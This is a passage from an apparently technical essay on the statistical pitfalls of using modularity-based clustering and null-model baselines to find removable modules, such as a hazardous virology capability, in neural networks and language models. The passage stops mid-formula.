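Both algorithms put each neuron in exactly one group. If superposition is common, no single assignment can suit all the features that a neuron helps represent.

### Small modules that vanish into their neighbors

*Quality functions in community detection* (Fortunato, 2007) shows how Q can obscure an obvious division. Its example is a ring of 30 cliques, each a group of five nodes that are all linked to one another, with a single link joining each clique to the next. The graph has 330 links, 300 of them inside cliques.

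| Division | Share of links inside groups | Share expected at random | Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 separate cliques | 300/330 = 0.909 | 1/30 = 0.033 | 0.876 |
| 15 pairs of neighboring cliques | 315/330 = 0.955 | 1/15 = 0.067 | 0.888 |

The wrong division scores higher because of the null model. Each clique has a total degree of 22, so random rewiring would put 22 × 22/660 = 0.73 links on average between two neighboring cliques. The one real link exceeds that number, so merging them raises Q. In a ring of only 20 cliques, random rewiring would put 1.1 links on average between neighbors, and the division into separate cliques scores higher. The best-scoring division therefore depends on the size of the whole network even when the cliques are the same, a problem called the resolution limit.

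The formula for ΔQ implies that merging two groups raises Q if the share of the first group's links that lead to the second exceeds the second group's share of the whole network. In a graph of 430,000 neurons with similar degrees, a general-biology group of 5,000 neurons makes up 1.2% of the network. Merging a virology group of 500 neurons with it raises Q if more than 1.2% of the virology group's links lead to the biology group, even if all the rest stay inside the virology group.

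A hazardous module is likely to be small and to sit in a huge network alongside closely related modules, which is the worst case for Q. The researcher would see a single biology group, delete it, find that the model had lost its immunology knowledge too, and wrongly conclude that the model's virology can't be separated from the rest of its biology.

Some graphs avoid this problem. In *The performance of modularity maximization in practical contexts*, Good, de Montjoye and Clauset (2009) kept the total weight inside and outside each clique the same, but spread the outside weight evenly over all the other cliques. Merging cliques then never raised Q. A graph of neural network weights is also dense and weighted, so unrelated modules in it might stay separate. But a virology module whose outside links mostly lead to biology could still be merged with it.

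Multiplying the second term of Q by a resolution parameter, λ, can prevent such merges, because raising λ favors smaller groups. Any λ above 1.36 makes the 30 separate cliques score higher than the 15 pairs. However, *Limits of modularity maximization in community detection* (Lancichinetti and Fortunato, 2011) shows that a high λ also breaks up large groups that have no internal divisions. If 20% of the virology group's links led to biology, keeping the two apart would take a λ above 17. But by the paper's formula, a group with a tenth of the network's links breaks up at about λ = 10, even if it is a clique.

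Sometimes no value of λ works. Lancichinetti and Fortunato describe two 13-node cliques attached to a larger group whose nodes average 100 random links each. Once the larger group exceeds about 230 nodes, every value of λ either merges the cliques or splits the larger group. Kehagias and Pitsoulis (2012), in *Bad Communities with High Modularity*, add that maximizing Q can produce too many groups even without λ, because Q's second term rewards groups of equal size. In a graph made of separate chains, cutting the chains into equal pieces can give a higher Q than leaving each one whole.

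Running the algorithm at several resolutions is still worthwhile because it can reveal groups that a single setting hides. Shilov and colleagues used the Leiden algorithm, a refinement of Louvain, with a score that compares the links inside a group with a fixed threshold instead of a randomly rewired graph. At the best single threshold, their groups accounted for part of the model's prediction on 5.7% of new prompts. Pooling six thresholds raised this to 10.3%, and going from six to 14 added less than 0.1 percentage points. More thresholds would probably have added little, but other groups may still exist. They note that their method misses a mechanism if too few prompts activate it, and hazardous virology is rare in the educational text, Wikipedia articles and mathematics that supplied most of their prompts.

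Researchers can test what a clustering algorithm misses by running it on an artificial graph with known, planted groups and checking whether it recovers them. Lancichinetti and Fortunato used graphs whose groups vary widely in size, with a mixing parameter that sets the share of each node's links leading out of its group. Multiresolution versions of Q often failed at every setting, even on groups that other methods found easily. For a hazardous capability, the planted graph should match the real one in size and degrees and contain a small group next to a large, related one. If the algorithm misses the small group, its failure to find a virology module in the real network is no evidence that none exists. Finding the small group would be less conclusive, because real modules may not resemble the planted ones.

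### Many divisions with nearly the same score

Even when the right division has the highest Q, many wrong divisions score almost as high. In a network of k equally large groups, merging two of them lowers Q by at most 2/k², which is 0.005 for 20 groups. Good and colleagues calculate that there are at least 2ᵏ⁻¹ ways to combine connected groups, or 524,288 for 20 groups, and far more if every group has links to every other. Combining many groups at once lowers Q noticeably, but a great many of the alternatives still score close to the maximum. They call this problem degeneracy, and it gets worse as a network becomes more modular.

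Degeneracy explains why Louvain easily finds a division with a high Q, and why any one such division is a poor guide to which neurons to delete. In three metabolic networks, Good and colleagues found that high-scoring divisions could differ in the sizes of their groups and in which nodes belonged to the largest ones.

Louvain visits nodes in random order, so its groups can vary between runs, and repeating it shows by how much. The Jaccard index measures agreement between two runs as the share of node pairs grouped together in both, out of all pairs grouped together in at least one. The adjusted Rand index, another measure of agreement, is 1 for identical groupings and averages 0 for unrelated ones. Wang compared one Louvain run on the GPT-2 heads with nine others and found a mean adjusted Rand index of 0.84 and a minimum of 0.67. All ten runs put the five induction heads, which help the model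 copy repeated text, in the same group. The core of a group can be stable while its boundary shifts, and a plan to delete the group depends on both.

*Unraveling the cognitive patterns of Large Language Models through module communities* (2025) combines 100 Louvain runs. It records how often each pair of nodes lands in the same group, then clusters the nodes by those frequencies. This could expose the resolution limit on the ring of cliques, since a clique might merge with its left neighbor in some runs and its right neighbor in others. But a virology module connected mainly to biology would probably merge with it in every run, so combining the runs would not reveal the mistake.

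Repeating the algorithm on one graph also does not test the graph itself. Shilov and colleagues found that their groups were sensitive to the data used to compute the links, so a stronger check is to rebuild the graph from a different sample of text and cluster it again.

### High scores without communities

A random graph has no communities, but an algorithm that searches enough divisions will find one that looks good by chance. Lancichinetti and Fortunato use an estimate that the best Q for splitting a random graph in two is about 0.765/√c, if every node has c links. That gives 0.17 for 20 links per node and 0.24 for 10, so sparse graphs are the most misleading. Letting the algorithm choose the number of groups can only raise the best Q. Fortunato notes that in practice a Q of about 0.3 to 0.4 tends to accompany well-defined communities, but warns against relying on these numbers because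 the highest possible Q usually grows with the size of the network.

Wang's division of the GPT-2 heads has a Q of 0.283. Its graph has about 15 links per head, and a random graph that dense would reach roughly 0.20 when split into only two groups, so the score by itself is weak evidence of communities. The induction heads fall into one group, which is better evidence because Wang identified those heads by their behavior and built the graph from weights alone.

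The usual check is to run the same algorithm on randomized versions of the graph and compare the best scores, though the result depends on what the randomization preserves. Running it on a planted test graph with the mixing parameter set to 1, so that every link joins two different groups, also shows how high a score it gives when there are no communities to find. If the real graph scores higher than the randomized ones, its links are not random in that particular way, but they may form some structure other than communities.

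Trees, which are graphs without loops, are an example. Each connected part of a tree has the fewest links that can hold it together. *Communities and bottlenecks* (Bagrow, 2012) calculates Q for a regular tree whose root has 11 branches and whose later nodes each split into ten more, up to the fourth generation. Treating each branch as a group gives Q ≈ 0.91, because only 11 of about 12,000 links cross between groups. Louvain finds even higher scores in such trees, approaching the maximum of 1. A graph of a neural network can come close to a tree if the researcher keeps only each neuron's strongest one or two links.

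Comparison with random graphs does not catch this, since Bagrow's statistical tests rated most of the tree divisions as significant. Repeated runs may not catch it either, because the branches are real features of the graph. What does expose it is a measure of density inside the groups. For a group of n nodes and e links, Bagrow's measure rests on the fraction

(e − (n − 1)) / (n(n − 1)/2 − (n − 1))

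which is 0 for a tree and 1 for a clique. The measure needs adjusting for a graph that links only adjacent layers, where no three neurons can all have links to one another and even a tightly connected module scores well below 1.

A low-density group can still be useful for removal. A branch attached by a single link is easy to cut off, whatever its internal structure. But a branch in the graph need not serve any one capability. *Clustering units in neural networks* notes that modularity in graph theory differs from modularity in engineering.

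## Choosing the random networks to compare against

A clustering algorithm can find high-scoring groups even in a random graph. A Q of 0.475 therefore means little until it is compared with the Q of random networks, and the choice of those networks can reverse the conclusion.

The researcher has to randomize the network and repeat the search on each randomized copy. *Modularity and random graphs* (McDiarmid and Skerman, 2025) explains why comparing the result with random divisions of the original network doesn't work. If each node goes into one of k groups at random, on average 1/k of the links have both ends in the same group. The share that Q subtracts is at least 1/k for any division into k groups, so a random division scores below zero on average. A division found by a search algorithm will almost always score higher, even in a random graph.

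Random groups are a reasonable control if the group under test was chosen for some reason other than the links between its members. For example, *No Clustering, No Routing* (2025), a study of how language models process rare words, compares the modularity of a set of neurons with that of 100 random sets of the same size. If a clustering algorithm had chosen the neurons for their strong links, their modularity would automatically be higher than that of random sets.

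### What each null model holds fixed

A null model keeps some features of the real network and scrambles the rest. If the real network scores better than the null model, the features they share cannot fully explain its score.

Degree-preserving rewiring cuts every link in half and joins the loose ends at random, so each node keeps its number of links. Q already subtracts the share of links expected within groups under this rewiring, but only for one fixed division of the network. The algorithm picks the best of many divisions, which can produce a high Q by chance even in a random network, so the researcher still has to generate rewired networks and run the same search on them.

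An untrained network has the same architecture as the trained one, including the layers, their widths and any parallel branches the designers built in, but its weights are still at their random starting values. Training can change the sizes of the weights a great deal, so the two networks' weights may differ in size. A variant corrects for this by drawing new random weights for each matrix, with the same mean and variance as the trained matrix.

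Shuffling within layers randomly rearranges the entries of each weight matrix between two layers. Each matrix keeps the same weights, including the same number of zeros, but the weights no longer connect the same neurons. The shuffle also evens out the neurons' degrees, so if a few neurons in the trained network have unusually large weights, the network may differ from its shuffles for that reason alone. A stricter null model would also preserve degrees.

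A network trained on random labels has the same architecture and training procedure as the original, and it still has to fit its data. But the labels are unrelated to the inputs, so there is no real pattern to learn. This control takes the most compute of the four because each network needs its own training run.

### Twelve layers without modules

An artificial example shows how much the choice of random networks can matter. Suppose a network has 12 layers of n neurons each, with a link of weight 1 between every pair of neurons in adjacent layers. The neurons in a layer are interchangeable, so no group of them can have its own function. We divide the network into four blocks of three successive layers.

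The network has 11 pairs of adjacent layers, with n² links in each pair. Each block contains two of these pairs, so 8/11 of the links lie inside blocks. Counted in units of n², the first and last layers have a total degree of 1 each and the other ten have 2 each, which makes 22. The four blocks have total degrees of 5, 6, 6 and 5. So

Q = 8/11 − (5² + 6² + 6² + 5²)/22² = 8/11 − 122/484 ≈ 0.475

The number of neurons cancels out. Dividing the network into three blocks of four layers gives a slightly higher Q of 0.483, so an algorithm that maximizes Q would find at least that much "structure" here.

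Comparing against rewired graphs would make things worse. With 256 neurons per layer, the average neuron has 469 links. McDiarmid and Skerman show that the best Q of a simple random graph with c links per node is at most 3.06/√c, which is about 0.14 here. Rewired copies should therefore score far below 0.475, and the researcher would report highly significant modules. But the high score reflects only the rule that links join neighboring layers, which rewired copies can break by linking layer 1 directly to layer 9. Deleting one of the blocks would leave no path from input to output, so the model would lose every capability.

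Shuffling the weights within each layer exposes the mistake. All the weights are equal, so every shuffled copy is identical to the original and also scores 0.475. Untrained networks with the same 12 layers would score close to 0.475 too.

Another remedy is to change the null model inside Q. Bassett, Porter and colleagues (2012), in *Robust Detection of Dynamic Community Structure in Networks*, had this problem with finger-movement data, in which links joined only successive movements in a chain. They replaced the usual expected weight with the average link weight where a link exists and zero elsewhere. In the 12-layer network every link has the same weight, so the actual and expected weights are always equal and every division scores 0. Barber (2007), in *Modularity and community detection in bipartite networks*, built a null model for graphs with two kinds of node and links only between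 the kinds, such as a graph of the neurons in two adjacent layers.

Transformers are different because the residual stream connects every layer to every later one. If all those links had equal weight, each node would be linked equally to every node outside its own layer. McDiarmid and Skerman note that no division of such a graph scores above zero, so blocks of neighboring layers would no longer look like modules. But in a real transformer, the links may be stronger between nearby layers, which could make those blocks reappear. The null model should therefore preserve the average link strength between each pair of layers.

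### Filan and colleagues' shuffled networks

Filan and colleagues first applied the shuffle test in *Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular* (2020), which they later replaced with *Clusterability in Neural Networks*. They trained small image classifiers with four hidden layers of 256 neurons and pruned them until 90% of the weights were zero. They divided each network into four groups and compared its n-cut with those of 320 shuffled copies.

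The results depended on the training images. All ten networks trained on pictures of clothing (Fashion-MNIST) were more clusterable than all their shuffled versions, as were seven of the ten trained on handwritten digits (MNIST). Of the ten trained on small photographs (CIFAR-10), only one was more clusterable than all its shuffled versions, and five were less clusterable than all of theirs.

A comparison with untrained networks would have hidden this failure. The CIFAR-10 networks had an average n-cut of 2.06, well below the 2.3 to 2.45 of untrained networks, so they would have looked modular. But their shuffled copies averaged 2.00, because shuffling kept the pruning and uneven weights, which were enough to lower the n-cut.

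In 2021 Filan and colleagues called the n-cut itself absolute clusterability, and compared it with the n-cuts of untrained networks. They used relative clusterability to mean how a network's n-cut compares with those of its own shuffles, usually 50. The table gives average results for 12 groups, where untrained networks have n-cuts of 10.2 to 10.4. Dropout is a training method that switches off random neurons at each step, and an L1 penalty pushes weights toward zero.

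| Network | n-cut | Average n-cut of its shuffles | Networks that beat all 50 shuffles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, standard training | 10.02 | 10.17 | 5 of 5 |
| Digits, pruned | 8.88 | 9.18 | 5 of 5 |
| Digits, dropout, pruned | 8.35 | 9.25 | 5 of 5 |
| Digits, L1 penalty | 9.06 | 6.50 | 0 of 5 |
| Random images, memorized, pruned | 8.75 | 9.15 | 10 of 10 |
| Random images, not learned, pruned | 9.34 | 9.33 | 0 of 10 |

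The networks trained with an L1 penalty appear more modular than untrained networks but much less modular than copies of themselves with shuffled weights. This is plausibly because they have few large weights, and scattering those at random leaves some small groups of neurons almost disconnected from the rest. If so, appearing less modular than the shuffled copies would be only weak evidence that a trained network lacks structure.

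A network can consistently beat its shuffles by too little to matter. After standard training, all five digit networks beat every shuffle, but on average 83.5% of a group's weight led outside the group, compared with 84.7% in the shuffles. ResNet-50, a much larger classifier, had an n-cut of 4.125, while its shuffles averaged 4.185 with a standard deviation of 0.001. The gap is 60 standard deviations, but the n-cut is only 1.4% lower. Someone who wants to delete a group needs to know how much of its weight leads outside it, and the significance test doesn't measure that.

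The result also varied with the architecture. Among small convolutional networks trained on the digits and clothing images without weight penalties, only 3 of 20 beat all their shuffled versions before pruning, and none did afterwards.

Filan and colleagues also trained networks on 3,000 images of random pixels with random labels, which gave the networks no subjects to divide their work between. Without dropout, all ten networks memorized the labels and had lower n-cuts than their shuffled versions. Their average n-cut was even slightly lower than that of the networks that had learned real digits. With 60,000 random images, the networks learned nothing and did no better than their shuffled versions. Groups therefore seem to form when a network fits its data, even if the data are noise, so a lower n-cut than the shuffled versions is no evidence that a group serves a subject such as virology.

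Dropout creates another difficulty. The networks trained with it beat their shuffles by the widest margin, but *Clustering units in neural networks* found that dropout raises Q by making neurons near-copies of one another. The copies form tight clusters, which reflect redundancy rather than a division of labor. According to the paper, the null model in Q, which comes from the study of random connections, may also be wrong for groups of neurons with similar functions.

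Researchers can also use shuffling to test what a network does. *Transformers Pretrained on Procedural Data Contain Modular Structures for Algorithmic Reasoning* (2025) shuffled a pretrained transformer's weights within each layer before training it on new tasks. On two of the tasks, shuffling sharply reduced the benefit of pretraining, so the benefit there depended on the weights' arrangement and not just their sizes. This is better evidence than a graph score that the arrangement matters, but it doesn't show where in the network any ability is located.

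### Untrained networks and the dead salmon

Methods other than clustering also need an untrained control. In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and ran a standard analysis. The analysis found regions that predicted the emotions in the photographs, because it tested many regions without correcting for chance. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that methods for explaining neural networks have a similar problem, since many of them produce plausible explanations for networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. It proposes running the entire method again on randomized networks and checking whether the trained one scores better.

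The paper tested this on BERT, an older language model, using probes, which are simple classifiers trained to read a property from a model's activations. Probes that predicted whether a film review was positive did much better than guessing in every layer of the trained model. But they were not statistically distinguishable from probes trained on 100 randomly reinitialized copies of BERT, although the later layers showed a growing advantage. Probes that predicted parts of speech beat those trained on the randomized copies only in the middle layers.

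A probe can succeed on a random network because the input words carry much of the information and random layers preserve some of it. A probe could probably pick out virology passages by words such as "capsid" even in a model with no knowledge of viruses, so its accuracy would not show where a model stores that knowledge.

What the comparison measures depends on which parts of the network are randomized. In another of the paper's experiments, the researchers predicted the latitude and longitude of places from a small language model's activations. The embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent tokens before the first layer, already explained about 45% of the variation. The researchers kept the embeddings and randomized only the layers above them, which lowered the figure to about 38% by the last layer. The trained model's final layers clearly beat that baseline. If the researchers had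 randomized the embeddings too, the comparison would have credited the later layers with information that was already in the embeddings.

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) compared several kinds of random network in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They tested sparse autoencoders, which rewrite a layer's activations as combinations of a few directions chosen from a large learned set. A language model then explained each direction, and another test scored how well the explanation predicted where the direction was active. For models with up to 6.9 billion parameters, these scores were often similar for trained and random models, especially the larger ones. On several measures, random models with weights of the same scale as the trained ones matched the trained models more closely than models at their true starting point did. The starting-point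 models were therefore a weaker control on those measures, although they are more convenient to use.

In the random models, the directions tended to respond to one or a few particular tokens, while in the trained models they became less tied to single tokens in later layers. A direction that responds to the word "virus" therefore needs more scrutiny than one that responds to differently worded descriptions of viral transmission.

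Some measures do separate trained models from random ones. In *SAEBench* (2025), probes reached 94% accuracy on a trained model and 84% on a random one. Training therefore accounts for ten points of accuracy, far fewer than the 44 suggested by comparing 94% with the 50% expected from guessing. The paper also notes that a random model cannot serve as a baseline for unlearning, because it already answers multiple-choice questions at chance and has no knowledge to remove.

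Another option is to randomize the tool used to study the network. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) kept the trained language model but fixed parts of the autoencoder at random values. The partly random autoencoders scored 0.87 for interpretability and 0.73 on a test of editing the model's behavior, compared with 0.90 and 0.72 for fully trained ones. High scores on these tests therefore do not show that an autoencoder has found directions that the model learned.

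*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls the comparison with random networks a low bar. Two incompatible explanations of the same behavior can both pass it, for instance when a model has two copies of a capability and each explanation covers a different copy.

### A baseline that reversed the result

Even a carefully built random baseline can mislead if it mixes groups of different sizes. Mahale (2026) gives an example in *Explanation Multiplicity*, which tests whether analysts using the same tool with different reasonable settings would explain a model the same way. The tool searched the smallest GPT-2 model for a circuit, a subset of the model's links that accounts for a behavior, in this case identifying which person named in a sentence receives something. A fixed rule then turned each circuit into a short statement of whether it lay mainly in early, middle or late layers and how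 widely it was spread.

Of 15,840 combinations of settings, 7,561 produced a circuit. The statements differed for 73.2% of all pairs, compared with 67.7% for random circuits with the same mix of sizes, so the discovered circuits seemed less consistent than random ones.

That conclusion was an artifact of circuit size. The circuits had between 10 and 10,000 of the model's 32,491 links. A random circuit with 1,000 links or more touches every attention head and feed-forward block, so all random circuits of that size produce the same statement, which made the random baseline look stable. When Mahale compared only circuits of the same size, the order reversed, and disagreement was 27.5% for discovered circuits and 42.3% for random ones.

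The corrected average also hides differences between circuit sizes. Circuits with exactly 10 or 10,000 links make up about 89% of the same-size pairs, so they largely determine the average. Between 500 and 2,000 links, the discovered circuits still disagree more often than the random ones. At 1,000 links, the discovered circuits disagree 51% of the time and the random ones never do, but a baseline that can produce only one answer is not a useful standard of consistency. The study covers only one model and one task, but the problem could affect any search that returns groups of different sizes. A candidate module of 500 neurons should be compared with random groups of 500 neurons, and the researcher should check that those groups can produce a range of results.

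### How many random networks to draw

Suppose that a researcher generates B random networks and runs the same search on each. The p-value estimates how often a network without the claimed structure would score at least as well as the real one:

p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as well) / (B + 1)

The 1 in the numerator prevents a p-value of zero, which no finite number of controls could justify. If the real network beats all B controls, p is 1/(B + 1). With 19 controls the minimum is exactly 0.05, so no result can meet a threshold of p < 0.05. With 50 controls the minimum is 1/51, or about 0.02, which is why Filan and colleagues reported their 2021 results at that level. With 100 it is just under 0.01, and with 320 it is about 0.003.

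The real and random networks also need the same search effort. Bassett and colleagues ran their algorithm 100 times on each real network and averaged the results, then ran it once on each of 100 randomized networks and averaged those. Comparing the best of 100 runs on the real network with single runs on the random ones would have favored the real network, because the algorithm's score varies from run to run.

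Testing many modules produces false alarms. If a researcher tests 100 candidate modules at the 0.05 level and none of them is real, about five will pass by chance. If the tests are independent, the probability that at least one passes is 99.4%. Even if five of the 100 are real and the test catches all five, about five of the other 95 will also pass, so about half of the modules that pass will be false positives.

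The simplest correction, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of tests. For 100 modules, each one then needs a p-value of 0.0005 or less, which takes at least 1,999 random networks. 100 random networks are enough for another method, which records only the best module score in each random network and compares the real modules' scores with those. A real module that scores higher than 95% of them has a better score than the whole search usually finds by chance.

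The number of tests includes every module at every setting the researcher tried. Clustering at ten resolutions, with 100 modules at each, means 1,000 tests and, at a threshold of 0.05, about 50 false alarms if no module is real. Shilov and colleagues found thousands of communities in Llama-3.1-8B, and testing that many at the same threshold would produce a hundred or more false alarms by chance. They judged their groups by switching neurons off instead of by graph scores, so this figure does not estimate the errors in their results. But anyone searching such a list for a virology module by graph score would need to confirm the best candidate on data not used to choose it.

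### Matching the null model to the claim

| Claim | Suitable null model | What beating it does not show |
|---|---|---|
| The graph has tighter groups than its neurons' degrees would produce | Degree-preserving rewiring that allows links only between layers that can connect | That training created the groups or that they have separate functions |
| Training created the groups | Untrained networks with the same architecture and weights of the same scale | That the groups reflect the subjects in the training data |
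| The arrangement of the weights matters, not just their sizes | Weights shuffled within each layer; in a pruned network, also a shuffle of only the nonzero weights | That the groups divide the work, since networks that memorize noise also pass |
| The groups reflect real patterns in the data | Networks trained on the same inputs with random labels | That any one group carries the hazardous capability |
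| A direction represents virology because of what the layers learned | The same search on a model with its original embeddings and randomized layers | That the model uses the direction when it answers questions |
| One particular group is unusually tightly connected | The best group of the same size that the same search finds in each randomized network | That deleting the group removes the capability and little else |

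## Checking whether clusters match capabilities

A network can contain groups of neurons that are more tightly connected than any null model predicts without dividing its work between those groups. *Extreme sparsity gives rise to functional specialization* (Béna and Goodman, 2021) showed this using a network built from two modules of 100 neurons each. Each module received an image of a different handwritten digit. The network had to report the first digit if both were odd or both were even, and the second digit otherwise. Each module could therefore specialize in its own digit and pass the other module just one bit, indicating whether that digit was odd or even.

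If p is the share of possible links between the modules that exist, the modularity score is

Q = (1 − p) / 2(1 + p)

so it cannot exceed 0.5. At Q = 0.35, with about 18% of the possible links in place, the modules showed little or no specialization. On two of the three measures, specialization began to rise only above Q = 0.49, with fewer than 1% of the links in place. A later version of the experiment, which Béna and Goodman (2025) describe in *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints*, used modules of 25 neurons and again found only weak specialization at scores above 0.4. These are toy networks, but the task was easy to divide, much easier than separating virology from immunology.

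Showing that a cluster serves a capability requires evidence other than the links. A researcher can check whether the clusters match known labels, whether removing a cluster does unusual damage (importance), and whether the neurons in a cluster respond to the same thing (coherence).

### Agreement with labels

The Rand index compares two groupings of the same items. It is the share of pairs on which they agree, either by putting both items together or by keeping them apart. Unrelated groupings can score high. If someone splits 50 skills at random into ten groups of five, and then does it again, the two splits agree on 85% of pairs on average, because most pairs are apart in both. The adjusted Rand index (ARI) corrects for this:

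ARI = (RI − E[RI]) / (1 − E[RI])

RI is the observed Rand index and E[RI] is its average for random groupings. If two groupings of the 50 skills agree on 90% of pairs, and random groupings would agree on 85%, the ARI is only 0.05/0.15 = 0.33. A negative ARI means the two groupings agree less than expected by chance.

The correction needs its own null model. The usual one, according to *Element-centric clustering comparison unifies overlaps and hierarchy* (2017), shuffles the items among groups of fixed sizes. *The Impact of Random Models on Clustering Similarity* (2017) calculates the baseline for other kinds of random grouping. The choice of null model can change the score.

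A low ARI is hard to interpret because the clustering may have failed or the labels may be the wrong ones. *Community detection in networks* (2014) compared clusters with node labels in a collection of real networks and found a poor match for every clustering method it tried. *The ground truth about metadata and community detection in networks* (2016) argues that node labels in a real network cannot count as its true communities, because nobody knows the process that produced the links. A high ARI shows that clusters match the labels, but not that the network depends on those clusters for anything.

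### Importance and coherence in image classifiers

In *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks*, Hod, Filan and colleagues (2021) developed an early test of clusters' importance and coherence. They clustered the neurons of image classifiers, linking them by either weights or correlations between activations. They then split each cluster by layer and compared each piece with 19 random groups of the same size from the same layer.

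They measured a group's importance by cutting its connections and recording the drop in accuracy. They measured coherence mainly in two ways. First, they compared the image class that the cut harmed most with the class it harmed least. The gap is large if the group serves particular classes. Second, they searched for an image that activates the whole group as strongly as possible. If a single image can activate the whole group strongly, the neurons probably respond to related features.

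Each cluster then receives a rank among the 20 groups, expressed as a fraction p. A cluster that does more damage than all 19 random groups has p = 0.025, and one that does less than all of them has p = 0.975. The Fisher statistic combines the ranks of n clusters:

F = −(1/n) Σ ln pᵢ

The expected value of F by chance is 0.98. Because of the logarithm, top-ranked clusters affect F much more than bottom-ranked ones: p = 0.025 adds 3.69 to the sum, while p = 0.975 adds 0.03. If half the clusters ranked first and half ranked last, F would be 1.86, even though the clusters would rank no higher on average than random groups. Hod and colleagues therefore also report an effect measure, the average of 2x/(x + μ), where x is a cluster's result and μ is the mean for its random groups. A value of 1 means no difference.

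The table shows the results for clusters found from the weights of the whole network.

| Network | Importance, Fisher | Importance, effect | Class gap, Fisher | Class gap, effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, digits | 2.13 | 1.12 | 0.91 | 0.70 |
| Small convolutional, digits | 1.29 | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.53 |
| VGG, small photographs | 1.50 | 0.68 | 2.12 | 0.41 |
| VGG-16, large photographs | 2.54 | 1.21 | 0.49 | 0.79 |
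| ResNet18, large photographs | 1.42 | 0.93 | 1.13 | 0.96 |

In all 20 combinations of network and clustering method, the Fisher statistic for importance was above 0.98, but the effect measure was above 1 in only seven. The clusterings found more groups of high importance than chance would, though the average cluster was often less important than a random group.

The class results matter more for removing a capability, because a class is the closest equivalent to a subject in these networks. The average gap was smaller for clusters than for random groups in all 20 combinations. Even in VGG-16, where losing a cluster reduced accuracy more than losing a random group, the damage was more even across classes. The one high Fisher statistic, 2.12, suggests that a few clusters in the VGG networks mattered more for certain classes.

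The clusters did better on features of the input. In most combinations, a single image could activate a whole cluster more strongly than a random group. The largest advantage, roughly twofold, came from clusters built from correlations in the VGG networks. This result is partly circular, since neurons that are active together are easy to activate together. Clusters built from weights avoid the circularity, but their advantage was at most about 20% and sometimes absent.

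The same paper shows that a cluster can have a clear function that does not match any class. Hod and colleagues trained networks on images of two digits side by side, with the last digit of their sum as the correct answer. Almost all the clusters in the first layer responded mainly to the left half of the image or mainly to the right half. Because the clusters were divided by position, deleting one would not remove the network's ability to recognize a particular digit, such as seven.

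Hod and colleagues present their method as a way to screen for groups worth studying. It does not identify what a group does. Because nineteen controls are too few to confirm any single group, the test applies to a clustering as a whole.

### Skills, datasets and blocks in Llama models

Language models have no fixed list of classes, so the labels have to come from elsewhere. In *Unraveling the cognitive patterns of Large Language Models through module communities*, Bhandari, Chen and Gao took theirs from cognitive science. They studied Llama 2, its chat version and a related model called Vicuna. The parts they grouped were blocks, each one a whole weight matrix from a layer's attention or feed-forward component. With seven blocks in each of 32 layers, a model has 224 blocks of about 30 million weights each. They built the network in five steps:

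1. GPT-3.5 read up to 100 questions from each of 174 multiple-choice datasets and marked which of 53 skills each question required. The number of marks links a skill to a dataset.
2. A pruning tool removed the weights that seemed to matter least for each dataset. The share of a block's weights that survived, reduced if pruning changed the model's accuracy, links the dataset to the block.
3. Multiplying the two tables of links connects each skill to each block.
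4. Two blocks are linked if they have strong links to the same skills, and two skills are linked if they have strong links to the same blocks.
5. The researchers thinned out these dense networks and ran the Louvain algorithm on them.

They then compared the communities of skills with four categories from cognitive science: memory and attention, executive function, language, and social cognition. The ARI stayed between about −0.05 and 0.08 for all three models at every level of pruning, so the match was no better than chance. The labels may partly explain this, because they describe human minds and include echoic memory, the brief memory of a sound, which is hard to apply to a model that only reads text.

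The communities of blocks differed in their skills, with p-values below 0.05. But the network links blocks with similar skills, so clustering it should produce groups with different skills even if the model is not organized into such groups.

The tuning experiment is more informative because it changes the model. Bhandari and colleagues matched datasets to communities with similar skills and trained only the blocks in the matching community. For comparison, they trained an equal number of random blocks or all the blocks. Training the community changed its weights the most but didn't improve accuracy over training random blocks. Training all the blocks gave the highest accuracy.

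They conclude that the models' knowledge is distributed. The result is evidence against a strong link between these communities and skills, but it has three weaknesses as evidence about removal. First, each random block was of the same type as the one it replaced and came from only one or two layers away. If neighboring layers do similar work, the two sets would perform alike even if the capability were confined to that region of the model. Second, the validation sets had 100 questions, so an accuracy near 50% has a standard error of about five points, which could hide a modest advantage. Third, removal depends on where existing knowledge is stored, and training shows only where a model can learn something new. The blocks are also so large that a few thousand neurons storing virology knowledge could sit inside them without affecting any of the results.

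### Links created by projection

Linking blocks because they share a skill or a dataset is called projection, and it can create communities on its own. If one dataset is linked to ten blocks, projection removes the dataset and links every pair of those blocks, which turns 10 links into 10 × 9/2 = 45. A dataset linked to 100 blocks would create 4,950 links. Each dataset leaves a clique, the kind of dense group that clustering algorithms are designed to detect.

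The null model must therefore randomize the links before the projection. Suppose that 200 blocks are randomly assigned to 20 datasets, with ten blocks per dataset and one dataset per block. Projection produces 20 separate cliques, with Q = 1 − 1/20 = 0.95. If a researcher rewires the 900 projected links, the cliques break up and Q falls sharply, so the original groups look highly significant. If the researcher instead rewires the 200 original links and projects again, the result is always 20 cliques with Q = 0.95, so only this second comparison shows that random assignment can account for the groups.

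This is standard advice in network science. *The Statistical Physics of Real-World Networks* (2018) recommends null models that preserve information about both kinds of node in the original network. In simulations based on real data, *A simple bipartite graph projection model for clustering in networks* (2020) found that projection alone could explain much of the clustering in some datasets. Arthur's *Modularity and Projection of Bipartite Networks* (2019) built the correction into the modularity score by rewiring the original network and then projecting it. Maximizing the corrected score often produced nearly the same groups as maximizing the ordinary one. The choice of null model may therefore matter less for finding groups than for judging whether they are credible.

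Bhandari and colleagues report no control of this kind. Louvain's score compares the projected network only with rewired versions of itself. The researchers also pruned some models at random and found that pruning for a particular dataset left a different pattern, but this tests the pruning, not the communities. A suitable control would shuffle the links between datasets and blocks, keep each dataset's and block's total roughly the same, and repeat every later step. It would also show whether the communities merely reflect block type, which is possible because attention and feed-forward blocks lost clearly different shares of their weights under one pruning strategy.

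### Modules named by a language model

Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Decoupled Function Modules in Large Language Models*, avoided projection by grouping neurons and prompts together. They ran 8,400 prompts through three Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters and recorded how active each neuron was on each prompt. Their algorithm looks for K modules, each a set of neurons paired with a set of prompts, and tries to maximize

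L = ξ × B

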